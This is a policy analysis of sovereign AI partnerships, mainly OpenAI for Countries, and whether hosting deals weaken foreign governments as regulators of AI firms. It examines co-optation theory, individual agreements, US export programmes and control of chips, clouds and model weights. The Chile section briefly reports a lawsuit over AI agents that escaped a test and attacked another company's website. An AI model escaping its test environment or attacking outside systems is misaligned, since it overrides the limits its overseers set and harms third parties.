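# Sovereign AI partnerships and whether they turn foreign governments from checks on AI firms into stakeholders

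## Foreign governments as a check on a leading AI firm

Sovereign AI partnerships are agreements between a company that builds advanced AI models and a national government, or firms that the government owns or backs. The company may help build a data centre in the country, supply its models to public services, or train officials to use them. Some agreements are contracts, and others are non-binding memoranda. In May 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched a programme for such deals called OpenAI for Countries, and said that many countries had asked for help building data centres like its American ones (OpenAI, 2025).

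Governments that partner with AI firms also tax them, investigate them and write rules for them. A check on a firm is an outside actor that can and will penalize it for abusing or over-extending its power. Foreign governments are useful checks because they stand outside the firm's home politics. If Washington shielded an American AI company, the European Commission or the Australian parliament could still act against it. Critics of the partnerships fear that a government will find reasons not to act against a firm if its tax office runs on the firm's models, or if it has a half-built campus with the firm as tenant.

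The fear that partnerships will weaken foreign governments as a check on AI firms assumes that those governments are a meaningful check now. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunication agency, the ITU, casts doubt on this. It says that a few corporations and countries control most of the computing hardware, talent and data that advanced AI requires, and that governments often have less power than people think. If a government would never have acted against a firm, signing a deal with that firm does not weaken it as a check.

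### The technology and the word "sovereign"

A frontier developer is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its models sit near the top of the AI stack, the layers that an AI service needs: electric power, a data centre, chips, cloud software, the model and the application that people use. Hardly any country has all of these at home. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that US firms design most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold two thirds of the world cloud computing market, according to figures cited in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026).

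Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through many chips to set its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A country can host inference and keep its citizens' data within its borders, yet still be unable to train such a model. Singh and Sengupta warn that storing data inside a country is not the same as controlling it, since a foreign company may still manage what the local servers hold. They add that a country can lose control later, as the supplier updates the model.

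Some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models without the developer's permission, which makes them attractive to states that want a fallback. In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, Chavez (2024) surveyed government-backed models in seven countries and found that all were open or intended to be, and that several were built on Meta's Llama. He also quoted Australia's national science agency, which thought a domestic model might become necessary if foreign ones became too expensive, became unavailable or changed abruptly.

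Sovereign AI is AI that a state controls to some stated degree, though the degree of control and the layer it covers differ from deal to deal. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counts nearly 130 government-backed sovereign AI projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from about 40 in some 30 countries in 2024. He finds six motives behind them: keeping data under domestic law, continuity of service, security and oversight, economic development, avoiding reliance on a single supplier, and protecting language and culture. As an example of the last motive, Yew and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 spurred Korean work on national models by describing the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts Seoul's official position.

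Sellers have their own versions of the term. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the chip maker Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a main driver and beneficiary of it since late 2023. The Trump administration offers partners what Chavez calls sovereignty at the deployment layer. The partner decides how to configure a system and what rules govern its use, while the chips, cloud and frontier models stay American or under American control. He thinks this may fully satisfy some countries, but it does little for a country that wants protection against Washington.

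### What a foreign government can do to a firm

A government has six main levers over an AI firm based elsewhere. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the country's size matters much more for some levers than for others.

| Lever | How it works | In a small state's hands | In a large state's or bloc's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | The state bans a product or sets conditions for selling it | Weak: the firm can do without the sales | Strong: the firm loses revenue and rivals gain its users |
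| Fines | A regulator charges the firm for breaking a rule | Weak: the firm may leave sooner than pay a very large one | Strong while the firm has customers and assets there |
| Procurement | Ministries choose suppliers and write conditions into contracts | Enough to shape one contract, seldom the product | Fairly strong: suppliers design for a big buyer |
| Land and power | The state grants or refuses sites, permits and grid connections | Strong where electricity is plentiful, otherwise slight | Strong where it has sites that can connect quickly |
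| Capital | State funds invest in the firm or its data centres, or decline to | Strong for a few rich states, absent for the rest | Depends on public finances more than on population |
| Joint action | Several states adopt one rule or buy together | Often the only route to real weight | Adds weight and stops the firm playing states off against each other |

The leverage a government gains from fines depends on the size of its market, even when the law is the same. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A country of two million people could adopt the same rule, but the firm would weigh the fine against what it earns there. The force of procurement rules also depends on the buyer's size. The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework ties sovereignty to less reliance on non-EU technology,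 and Chavez expects American offers to score poorly under such rules, some of which he regards as disguised trade barriers.

Land and electricity are different, because the firm needs them wherever they are. Yew and colleagues note that Nvidia lobbied the Japanese government to generate more electricity for AI, which suggests that a host with electricity to spare has much to offer. States with neither electricity nor capital are left with joint action. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI playbook for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, on the premise that small states gain sovereignty through coalitions that pool demand and talent. Such coalitions are fragile, though, because each member may do better by signing a separate deal.

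A government can put pressure on an AI firm by restricting its market access, fining it or refusing to buy from it. It can also withhold land, electricity or capital that the firm wants, but signing a partnership usually means handing some of these over. The government may therefore lose part of its leverage by becoming a partner, unless it keeps a way to take back what it gave.

### Co-optation

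The idea of co-optation comes from the American sociologist Philip Selznick. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. He defined co-optation as the absorption of new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. According to Encyclopedia.com's summary of Selznick in its dictionary entry *co-optation*, organisations choose these outsiders for their standing or knowledge, or because they could endanger something the organisation cares about.

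Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation shares only the appearance of power. It sets up committees and local associations and gives people titles and administrative chores, but still makes the decisions. In informal co-optation, it shares power itself, usually quietly, because some group is strong enough to demand it. The Authority did both. It enlisted farmers in voluntary associations with little say over policy, and it left much of its agricultural programme to the region's land-grant colleges and the farm interests around them. Those allies defended the Authority politically. In return, they pushed it to serve their own interests, so much that it fought other New Deal agencies and gave up much of its plan to keep reservoir land in public ownership.

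When people use "co-optation" as a term of abuse, they tend to overlook that an organisation gives up some control when it shares real power in return for support. A seat on an advisory board and a flag on the data centre give a government only the appearance of power. If the government can switch off the electricity or vote a large block of shares, it has some real power over the firm and may end up controlling it. Whether a partnership weakens or strengthens the host government therefore depends on the form it takes.

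Selznick's interpretation of the Authority has critics. *Power Plays*, a later history, puts conflict and outright domination at the centre of the Authority's early years. An agency courting local farmers also differs from a company courting a state that has courts and an army. Kruck and Zangl's *Trading privileges for support* analyses a closer case from international relations, in which international institutions co-opt rising powers by giving them privileges in return for their backing.

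Kruck and Zangl describe co-optation as a deliberate strategy, but an AI partnership could make a government less willing to check a firm even if the firm never planned it. A minister deciding whether to back an investigation weighs what the country might lose, and that loss is the same whether the firm signed the deal to make regulators more lenient or to find cheap electricity and paying customers. *New Organizational Leadership*, an article on global economic governance, credits Selznick with showing that co-optation can have unintended consequences and can even shift leadership from one organisation to another. Neither a firm's sincere denial of such a plan nor evidence of an ambitious sales team therefore reveals much about the partnership's effect on the government.

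### The argument in five steps

The argument that partnerships turn governments from checks on AI firms into stakeholders has five steps, and one can say what evidence would count against each.

1. The deal creates something that the government would lose. This may be dependence, meaning the loss it would suffer if the supply ended, after it had used its best alternative. Or it may be a stake: what the government gains when the firm prospers and loses when it does not, apart from its own use of the product. A ministry that moved its work to a rival's model within weeks, at little cost, would count against this step.
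2. The loss falls on the people who decide. A minister who cut the ribbon on a campus suffers if it closes, whereas a judge or a competition official may suffer nothing. The step fails where the power to fine or ban the firm lies with bodies that neither use the service nor take orders from those who signed.
3. Someone can credibly impose the loss. That could be the firm or its home government, and the threat is credible only if carrying it out would cost them less than giving way. A stake needs no threat at all, since a fine that hurts the firm also hurts the host's investment. Servers and models that the host can keep running alone would count against the step, as would a firm that stood to lose more from a cut-off than its customer.
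4. The government therefore forgoes action that it would otherwise take. The contrary evidence would be partner governments that go on investigating, fining and legislating as often as similar countries without deals, or as often as they themselves did before signing.
5. Enough governments do so that their combined check fails. One or two large holdouts could defeat this step, if the firm followed their rules everywhere to avoid maintaining separate products.

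The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time. Step 4 is the hardest to test, because governments leave firms alone for many reasons. Some want growth, some fear American tariffs, and some signed a partnership because they already liked the firm. In that last case, the deal would be a result of the leniency, so counting the partners that failed to regulate would overstate the effect of partnerships.

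### Who argues for which part

Writers on AI policy have argued separate parts of the case that sovereign AI partnerships turn foreign governments from checks on AI firms into stakeholders, and they do not all blame the same party. For the first step, Benaich (2025), a venture capitalist, argues that the harder nations push for independence in AI, the more dependent they become. His main example is the United Arab Emirates' Stargate project with OpenAI, which runs on American chips and software. He does not claim that the Emirates will regulate less.

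In the Financial Times article *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*, Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford and a former member of the European Parliament, covers the first and third steps. She predicts that partner countries will lose expertise at home and become structurally dependent on US technology. In her account, OpenAI will profit, but the US government will gain most and the president will hold power over partner countries, so the check most at risk is the one that allies exercise on Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* raises the possibility that technology companies themselves could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation.

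The plainest statement of the fourth step comes from a related debate, about governments buying shares in AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns that a state which owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, impose liability rules on it or break it up, and that giving up a small equity stake may cost the company less than punitive regulation would. This is close to the stake argument, but a foreign government that hosts a data centre need not own any of the firm. Chavez observed in 2024 that governments building AI act as market participants rather than regulators, but this was mainly a description of industrial policy.

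Among scholars, Yew and colleagues come closest to using the language of co-optation. They argue that companies now sell sovereignty as a product and so risk defining it on their own terms. They cite Grohmann and Costa Barbosa, who call this a "discursive co-option" of sovereignty, a phrase that refers to co-opting the word itself. They also cite Jang, who argues that the label can hide worldwide dependence on US firms while letting governments and companies advertise their commitment to independence. This pattern fits Selznick's concept of formal co-optation, and Quartz reports that critics use the phrase "sovereignty as a service" for the same gap between apparent and actual control.

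Yew and colleagues draw a historical parallel with oil. Aramco, then an American company, presented its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in nation-building, and the monarchy encouraged this account because it helped the monarchy's own claims to territory. Newer contracts later gave producing countries more formal ownership, but those countries often knew too little about company operations to use it. Yew and colleagues concede that the parallel is imperfect, since oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies present themselves as supplying one. The parallel also counts against predicting that host governments will become captive to AI companies, because the oil-producing states eventually took control of their oil.

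Other analysts dispute that dependence is a trap in the first place. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence": a government maps what it relies on at each layer of the stack, spreads its purchases over several suppliers and insists on systems that it can move. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* treats wide deployment of AI as a serious alternative to exclusive control over it. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, put the trade-off into a formula. Let *O* be a country's openness to foreign AI, from 0 (self-sufficiency) to 1. The benefits, *g* ln(1 + *kO*), grow more and more slowly, while the cost of exposure, *pO*, grows steadily. If α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty and λ its sensitivity to risk, the best level is

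*O*\* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*,

which for many plausible values lies somewhere between the extremes. The formula shows the shape of the choice and cannot say how open any real country should be, since the two picked the curves for simplicity. It does help to locate the disagreement, which is over *p*. A planner who thinks of exposure as the risk of an outage will choose a good deal of openness. One who also counts the investigations that the government might no longer dare to open will put *p* higher and choose less.

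## What the partnership agreements contain

The risk a government takes by signing with an AI firm depends on what it agrees to. Commitments vary widely even within the OpenAI for Countries programme. Chile has agreed to hold a monthly meeting, Estonia is putting a version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools, and the United Arab Emirates is hosting a one-gigawatt data-centre campus.

### OpenAI for Countries since May 2025

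OpenAI launched the programme on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, the American data-centre project it had announced in January with President Trump, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In its launch statement, OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres at home, give their citizens a ChatGPT adapted to local language and culture, and keep improving the security of its models. It also proposed national start-up funds combining local money with its own. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. The company wanted ten projects in the first phase.

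OpenAI said from the start that it would coordinate the deals with the US government. In a security paper added ten days later, it listed three principles: extending "our technology leadership", building an international coalition around American-made AI, and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. It said it was consulting the officials who run export controls, and that nobody would get access to its models without its direct approval. It also said it would assess the risk of each new model before deploying it, and warned that some models might be unsuitable for some locations. A country that hosts an OpenAI data centre may therefore get the newest model late or not at all.

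The Emirates became the first partner later that month. In December 2025, OpenAI put George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in charge of the programme. Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, according to Reuters' *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use* (2026), and no two deals had the same structure. Osborne was in Davos that month, pitching the programme to more officials.

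In its brief on sovereignty products, Stanford HAI counted 18 initiatives under way in June 2026, up from eleven in the earlier count. About half involved Stargate, six dealt only with education, and one, in Australia, was a computing investment outside Stargate. Stanford HAI also included OpenAI's separate education and European schemes, so some of the rise may come from broader counting. Chile has joined since. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* that Osborne was courting Canada for data centres in September.

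Stanford HAI also noted that OpenAI was backing away from large building projects in the United States, Britain and Norway, perhaps to show financial discipline before going public. OpenAI's 2026 deals with Malta, Singapore and Chile centre on software, training and staff rather than new campuses.

### Democratic rails and paying customers

OpenAI gives a political reason for the programme, saying that many countries would rather build on "democratic AI rails" than on authoritarian technology. Under its definition of democratic AI, people can choose how they use and direct AI, governments cannot use it to amass control, and firms compete freely. OpenAI argues that these conditions spread the benefits of AI and discourage the concentration of power.

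The first partner, the United Arab Emirates, fits this badly, because Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, classes it as "not free". According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI responds that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. OpenAI's security principles also limit how far power could disperse. Many more people could use the models, but OpenAI would still decide who had access, and the best infrastructure would stay in America.

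OpenAI also has a commercial reason for the partnerships. In the company's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), Osborne argues that most people use only a fraction of what the models can do. Among the 70 or so countries with the highest ChatGPT usage, some use three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others. He presents this gap as a danger to the countries that fall behind, but it is also a sales opportunity for OpenAI. The company's chief revenue officer spoke for it at the Singapore launch, and its head of government sales was the Chilean minister's main contact.

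OpenAI also needs electricity and chips. Its regional policy lead, Rod Solaimani, says in WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026) that its talks with the Emirates began in 2023 with whether there would be enough of either. Laws on where data may be kept are another motive. A ministry or bank that must process its data at home cannot use a model that runs only abroad, so OpenAI now offers local storage and processing in parts of Europe and Asia.

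### Six types of agreement

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties hope to do together. Usually each pays its own staff, no property changes hands, and a joint committee runs the work. A non-binding memorandum ends when either side loses interest. But some memoranda include a promise of money. Singapore signed one with OpenAI in May 2026, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* puts OpenAI's commitment at more than S$300 million. According to OpenAI (2026), Singapore will get the company's first applied AI lab outside the United States and more than 200 technical jobs over the next few years. OpenAI is paying to be in Singapore, and Singapore would have jobs to lose if the two fell out.

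Rented capacity involves far more money. OpenAI is working with other companies to build data centres in Norway and the Emirates and become their first customer and anchor tenant, whose commitment to rent makes a site worth building. Typically, investors provide the capital and own the site, they or a cloud company operate the machines, and OpenAI pays for the computing power. OpenAI keeps control of its models even though it does not own the site.

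The binding part of such a deal is the rental contract, which may be signed long after the announcement. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) describes a Stargate project in Argentina, led by Sur Energy, only as a hope. A tenant that has not yet signed for a fixed term can leave at little cost. OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026, a decision Stanford HAI describes as unilateral.

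A licence lets a school system, ministry or state company use a model, usually for a fee. OpenAI owns and runs the model, and both sides are bound until the contract ends, when the customer can leave by not renewing. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid consumer version. Abu Dhabi went further on 2 November 2026, when its government and state-linked companies signed four agreements with OpenAI. According to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, one brings OpenAI's models into the state oil company, ADNOC, and another applies them to investment analysis at the state fund Mubadala. A third translates regulations into a form that software can read, so that a model can help officials assess permit applications. A pilot for food imports is already running on chips inside the country, and officials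 still make the final decision.

The fourth Abu Dhabi agreement is a five-year pact between OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42, to spread OpenAI's products through government, business and education. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026) noted that the official statement gave no prices for any of the four agreements. OpenAI was seeking investment from Emirati state funds at the time. Even under the same kind of licence, a permit office that has rebuilt its checks around a model has more to undo than an office whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters.

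Training is cheaper and leaves neither side owning anything. OpenAI supplies workshops and advice, and the government supplies its officials' time. Chile's plan covers checking a model's output and protecting sensitive information, which are useful skills with any supplier. Singapore's includes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that experience is harder to apply to another supplier's products.

The start-up funds have turned out smaller than the launch offer suggested. Reuters' *Greece, OpenAI agree deal to boost innovation in schools, small businesses* (2025) reports that young companies in Greece get access to OpenAI's technology and credits for using it. Chile may get mentoring and technical guidance, and Singapore may get accelerator programmes. Credits use some of OpenAI's computing time and give it no share in the start-up. By the time a start-up has spent its credits, its product may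 run on OpenAI's models.

In joint investment, the government puts money into the firm's projects. OpenAI's security paper describes partner nations' commitments to invest in American Stargate sites as part of the programme, and the Emirates made such a commitment in 2025 alongside the campus in Abu Dhabi. The investor owns a share of what it finances and exits by selling that share, which may be hard to do quickly. Countries without that kind of capital can offer something else, and Stanford HAI cites Iceland, which traded language data for access.

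The table lists the best-documented deals up to November 2026. "Not stated" means that the announcements and news reports do not settle the point.

| Country | Date | Type | Binding? | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | Campus with OpenAI as first customer; Emirati investment in US sites | Announced as an agreement; terms not stated | Under construction |
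| Britain | 2025 | Data-centre project | Not stated | OpenAI paused it in April 2026 |
| Greece | 2025 | Memorandum on school licences and start-up credits | Not stated | Signed |
| Argentina | October 2025 | Proposed campus | No | Proposal |
| Norway | By January 2026 | Data centre with OpenAI as first customer | Not stated | OpenAI has pulled back |
| Estonia | By January 2026 | School licences | Not stated | In use or being introduced |
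| Australia | By June 2026 | Computing investment outside Stargate | Not stated | Under way in June 2026 |
| Malta | May 2026 | ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Not stated | Agreed |
| Singapore | May 2026 | Memorandum on a lab, training and start-ups | Memorandum with a spending pledge by OpenAI | Lab and jobs to follow over several years |
| Abu Dhabi (UAE) | November 2026 | Licences and a five-year sales partnership | Signed agreements; prices unpublished | Food-import pilot running |
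| Chile | November 2026 | Memorandum on administration, training and start-ups | No | Joint committee to meet monthly |

### Estonia's school licences

Estonia is introducing ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, in secondary schools across the country. The schools buy only accounts, while OpenAI owns and runs the model and the application. If the arrangement ended, the schools would lose lesson plans and whatever pupils had stored in the system, and teachers would have to change their habits. Ending it would not leave any buildings empty or lose investors money.

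How much that would hurt Estonia depends on the price, the length of the licence and whether schools have the right to take their records with them. Reuters reports none of these. If the licence lasted one year and schools could move their records, Estonia could make suppliers compete every year. A long licence that was nearly free at first would be worse, because the ministry would discover the real price only after schools had reorganised their teaching.

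Even an expensive licence would not necessarily stop regulators from acting against OpenAI. Estonia's data protection inspectorate, which would handle a complaint about pupils' data, does not run schools. Nor does the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act against OpenAI. The licence creates something to lose, as the first of the five steps requires, but the loss would fall mainly on the education ministry.

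### Chile's three-page memorandum

Ximena Lincolao, Chile's science minister, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a memorandum in California on 16 November 2026. OpenAI says it "sets no investment or purchasing commitment", and Chile's government says it is non-binding and grants no exclusivity. The newspaper El Mercurio obtained the three-page text, and Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) relays its findings that Chile need not buy a minimum amount and OpenAI need not build anything there. The two parties must settle the cost, privacy and security terms of any project separately.

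Under the agreement, OpenAI may help Chile's science ministry use AI in its own paperwork, give civil servants training suited to their jobs, and support Chilean start-ups. Officials and company representatives will meet monthly at first. They will judge success by time saved, quality of service and user satisfaction, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026). None of these measures would detect growing reliance on one supplier.

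The first phase of Chile's memorandum with OpenAI costs the state nothing. Public bodies that want specific projects will pay for them in the second phase, El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports. Chile could withdraw before the second phase and lose only some free advice, so the memorandum itself creates almost no dependence on OpenAI and no stake in it.

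Critics have therefore focused on what may follow. Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy, objects that the joint committee will choose the first public bodies to take part and the first uses, which lets a supplier help define the state's needs before any tender. She has also formally requested the text, which the government had not released, according to ABC Color's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026). The committee can recommend projects but cannot approve contracts or commit money. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a company can benefit considerably from shaping a specification that someone else approves.

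Lincolao replied that a memorandum is for exploring and talking, and that data changes hands only through a purchase or tender (quoted in La Nación's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI y descarta intercambio de datos*). Her reply answers the worry that Chile has already given citizens' data away, but not Yeomans's point about the tender. Claudia López, a researcher at Chile's national AI centre, raised the related objection that preferential treatment could turn one company into a privileged supplier holding a great deal of citizens' data. Chile has postponed its new data protection law until December 2027.

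The memorandum also followed months of ordinary sales contact. Cooperativa's *Los vínculos previos entre la ministra Lincolao y OpenAI* (2026) traces this contact to April 2026, when OpenAI and other technology companies took part in a training scheme for Chilean officials. Lincolao met OpenAI executives in May, and talks deepened in September. A week before the OpenAI agreement, she signed one with the voice-AI firm ElevenLabs, so she had not committed to a single company.

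Chile's agreement with OpenAI came at an awkward time, just after California's attorney general sued the company over AI agents that escaped a test in July and attacked another company's website. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a prominent Chilean computer scientist, asked whether Chile wanted to depend on such a firm and hoped that Congress or other ministries would take a position. They can still do so, because nothing in the reported terms stops Chile from investigating OpenAI or buying from a rival.

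### Washington's export programme

OpenAI says the Chilean partnership has the support of the US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's current term for AI, and the program began in late 2025 as the American AI Exports Program. It is based on Executive Order 14320, which did not need congressional approval and which a later president could revoke.

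The American AI Exports Program promotes packages of American technology to foreign governments and companies. A full package has five layers: chips and servers, systems for preparing data, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health or education. Consortia of companies put the packages together. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), a "pre-set" consortium keeps a full package ready for any approved buyer, while an "on-demand" consortium forms for a particular deal and supplies only the layers that deal needs.

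The commerce secretary chooses the consortia after consulting other departments and the White House science office. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* sets out the main tests. A package meets the US-content test if at least 51% of its hardware's value originates in the United States. Foreign companies may join unless they are located in China or under Chinese ownership or control. A proposal has a better chance if it targets a country that might otherwise buy from a Chinese rival.

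OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner" of the programme. The call for proposals uses a similar term, "anchor member", for the company that leads a consortium and submits its bid. An approved consortium may get introductions to foreign officials, faster export licence reviews and referrals for federal finance.

For a company that wants data centres abroad, the licences may be worth the most. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* that the Commerce Department approved the first 33 pre-set consortia on 16 November 2026, the day Chile signed. The department also tightened its chip controls that day. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that might sell large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries, and the new rule extends licensing to Brazil, Singapore and three other countries. Companies that Washington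 approves have a faster way to export chips under these controls.

Chile is buying no chips, so it is less clear what support its training memorandum needed, though diplomatic introductions seem most likely. For larger deals, the programme makes it harder to treat a partnership as a private sale, because American diplomats and trade officials present the packages as their government's own offer. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, warns that buyers may see attempts to build long-term partnerships as coercive, and that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to hedge between the United States and China. A government that wanted to penalize OpenAI would have to consider how the US officials who promoted the deal might react.

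### What other vendors sell

OpenAI's offer hands over unusually little of its technology. Stanford HAI compared it with those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and concluded that OpenAI sells access to AI while Nvidia promises ownership. OpenAI's partners can adapt its models to their language and needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. Stanford HAI discloses funding from companies it reviewed, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the brief's authors consults for Google. Stanford HAI still criticizes these companies, finding that their products tend to rearrange a country's dependence without ending it.

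Nvidia's main product for governments is the "AI factory", a data centre supplied as a complete design with chips, networking and software. Some take as little as 90 days to deploy. Stanford HAI found them in 25 countries by June 2026, often in the hands of a national telecoms company, and reports that sovereign AI earns Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. The buyer can own the machines and run open-weight models on them, including Nvidia's own, but would have to pay heavily to rewrite software if it switched to another chip maker.

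Microsoft, Google and AWS sell cloud services with different degrees of local control. In the version with the least, the American company owns and runs everything but adds technical safeguards. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. In another version, a local company runs the service. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs Google's technology, and Bleu, a French joint venture, runs Microsoft's. AWS has kept ownership of its European Sovereign Cloud but staffs it only with EU residents. For defence and intelligence agencies, all three companies offer systems disconnected from their global networks and managed by local staff with security clearances. These systems are the most likely to keep working if the supplier or the US government tries to shut them down, though Stanford HAI reports doubts about how isolated they are.

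Stanford HAI surveyed no Anthropic government programme comparable with OpenAI's. It mentions the company because of its dispute with the US Department of War, which followed Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. Smaller vendors used the dispute to argue that customers should not rely on a supplier that can withhold its product. Anthropic may still gain from Washington's sales effort. According to IT之家's account of a Wall Street Journal report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia are among the likely members of a planned list of "AI National Champions", companies that the administration wants to help win customers abroad.

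The brief mentions Mistral, a French developer, only in passing, as one of the European companies that release open-weight models. A government could keep running such a model after its dealings with Mistral ended, which no OpenAI for Countries licence for ChatGPT allows. The chips would probably still come from Nvidia.

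## How a government becomes dependent on one supplier

A government depends more on an AI supplier when more of its system would stop working without that supplier, and when moving the work elsewhere would cost more. Keeping servers inside the country may allow more of the system to run without the supplier, but it does little to reduce the cost of switching.

### Control from the chips to the model

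OpenAI's partnership in Germany involves a different company at nearly every layer of the AI stack, which makes it easier to see who controls what. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service they planned to launch in 2026 for the country's public administration and research institutions. According to OpenAI (2025), SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud will run the service using Microsoft's Azure cloud technology. SAP plans to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

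A local company that buys chips can keep using them if the manufacturer stops selling, but it still needs the manufacturer for replacements and often for software. Nvidia gives away NeMo, its toolkit for building and adapting models, but Yew and colleagues note that customers need a licence to use it in live services. The licence starts at $4,500 per GPU per year, so licensing a site with 4,000 GPUs would cost $18 million a year at that rate.

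In Germany, a German company called Delos will operate the servers, which means deciding who can log in, installing security fixes and restarting the system after a fault. Microsoft will still write new versions of the Azure software, and Delos could not keep the service secure for long without them.

OpenAI keeps the model's weights, so its partners could not continue running the model on their own after a dispute with the company.

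The developer of a closed model also decides when a new version replaces the old one. An office that has tested the old version on thousands of past cases may find that the new one judges some of them differently. An office that runs an open-weight model can keep the old version for as long as it likes, but has to find and fix problems itself.

Safety settings determine what a model refuses to do and how it treats disputed subjects. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes local versions of ChatGPT built on one global model. One of these, a pilot in Estonia, draws on the national curriculum. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, applies to the local versions too. Even American agencies that install ChatGPT Gov in their own Azure cloud must follow OpenAI's usage policies.

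Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the division of labour with partner countries in a talk: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). Partner countries choose what they use the model for, but OpenAI decides what the model will refuse, which is also part of the steering.

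Technical support depends on who has access to the model itself. If a closed model starts giving wrong answers, the customer can report the fault and change the instructions it gives the model, but only the developer can examine or retrain it. The table compares the German arrangement with a more ordinary ChatGPT licence and with an open-weight model on a government's own servers. "Not stated" means the point is unclear from the announcement.

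| | ChatGPT with European data storage | OpenAI for Germany | Open-weight model on government servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Europe | Germany | The government chooses |
| Operator of the servers | OpenAI and its cloud suppliers | Delos | The government or its contractor |
| Control of the weights | OpenAI | OpenAI | The government has its own copy |
| Timing of updates | OpenAI decides | Not stated | The government decides |
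| Safety settings | OpenAI decides | Not stated, though OpenAI's usage policies normally apply | The government can change them |
| Repairs to the model | OpenAI only | OpenAI only | Any engineer with the skill and hardware |
| Remaining foreign suppliers | OpenAI and its suppliers, for the whole service | OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip maker | The chip maker, and often the model's developer for new versions |

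The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of the sovereign AI projects in its index had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). It concluded that countries building data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly shift their exposure to another layer of American technology. Even developers who own their models' weights often rely on proprietary American tools to filter data and tune models (Benaich, 2025, *'Sovereign AI' is political branding*).

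### Control of data and control of the model

Governments often ask suppliers to keep their data local, and suppliers can do so without giving up control of the model. A school that chooses OpenAI's European storage and processing, for example, controls where its data is held but gains no more say over the next version of ChatGPT.

Storing data in Europe may not keep it from American authorities. The US CLOUD Act lets them demand data that American companies hold, including data stored abroad. Lawfare reports that critics of the big cloud companies argue that a contract to keep data in Europe cannot override this law or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* raised the same worry about OpenAI for Germany because the service uses Microsoft's Azure cloud. The worry is smaller when a local company runs the servers, since Microsoft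 can hand over only the data it can access. Stanford HAI describes this type of cloud as a shield against foreign demands for data.

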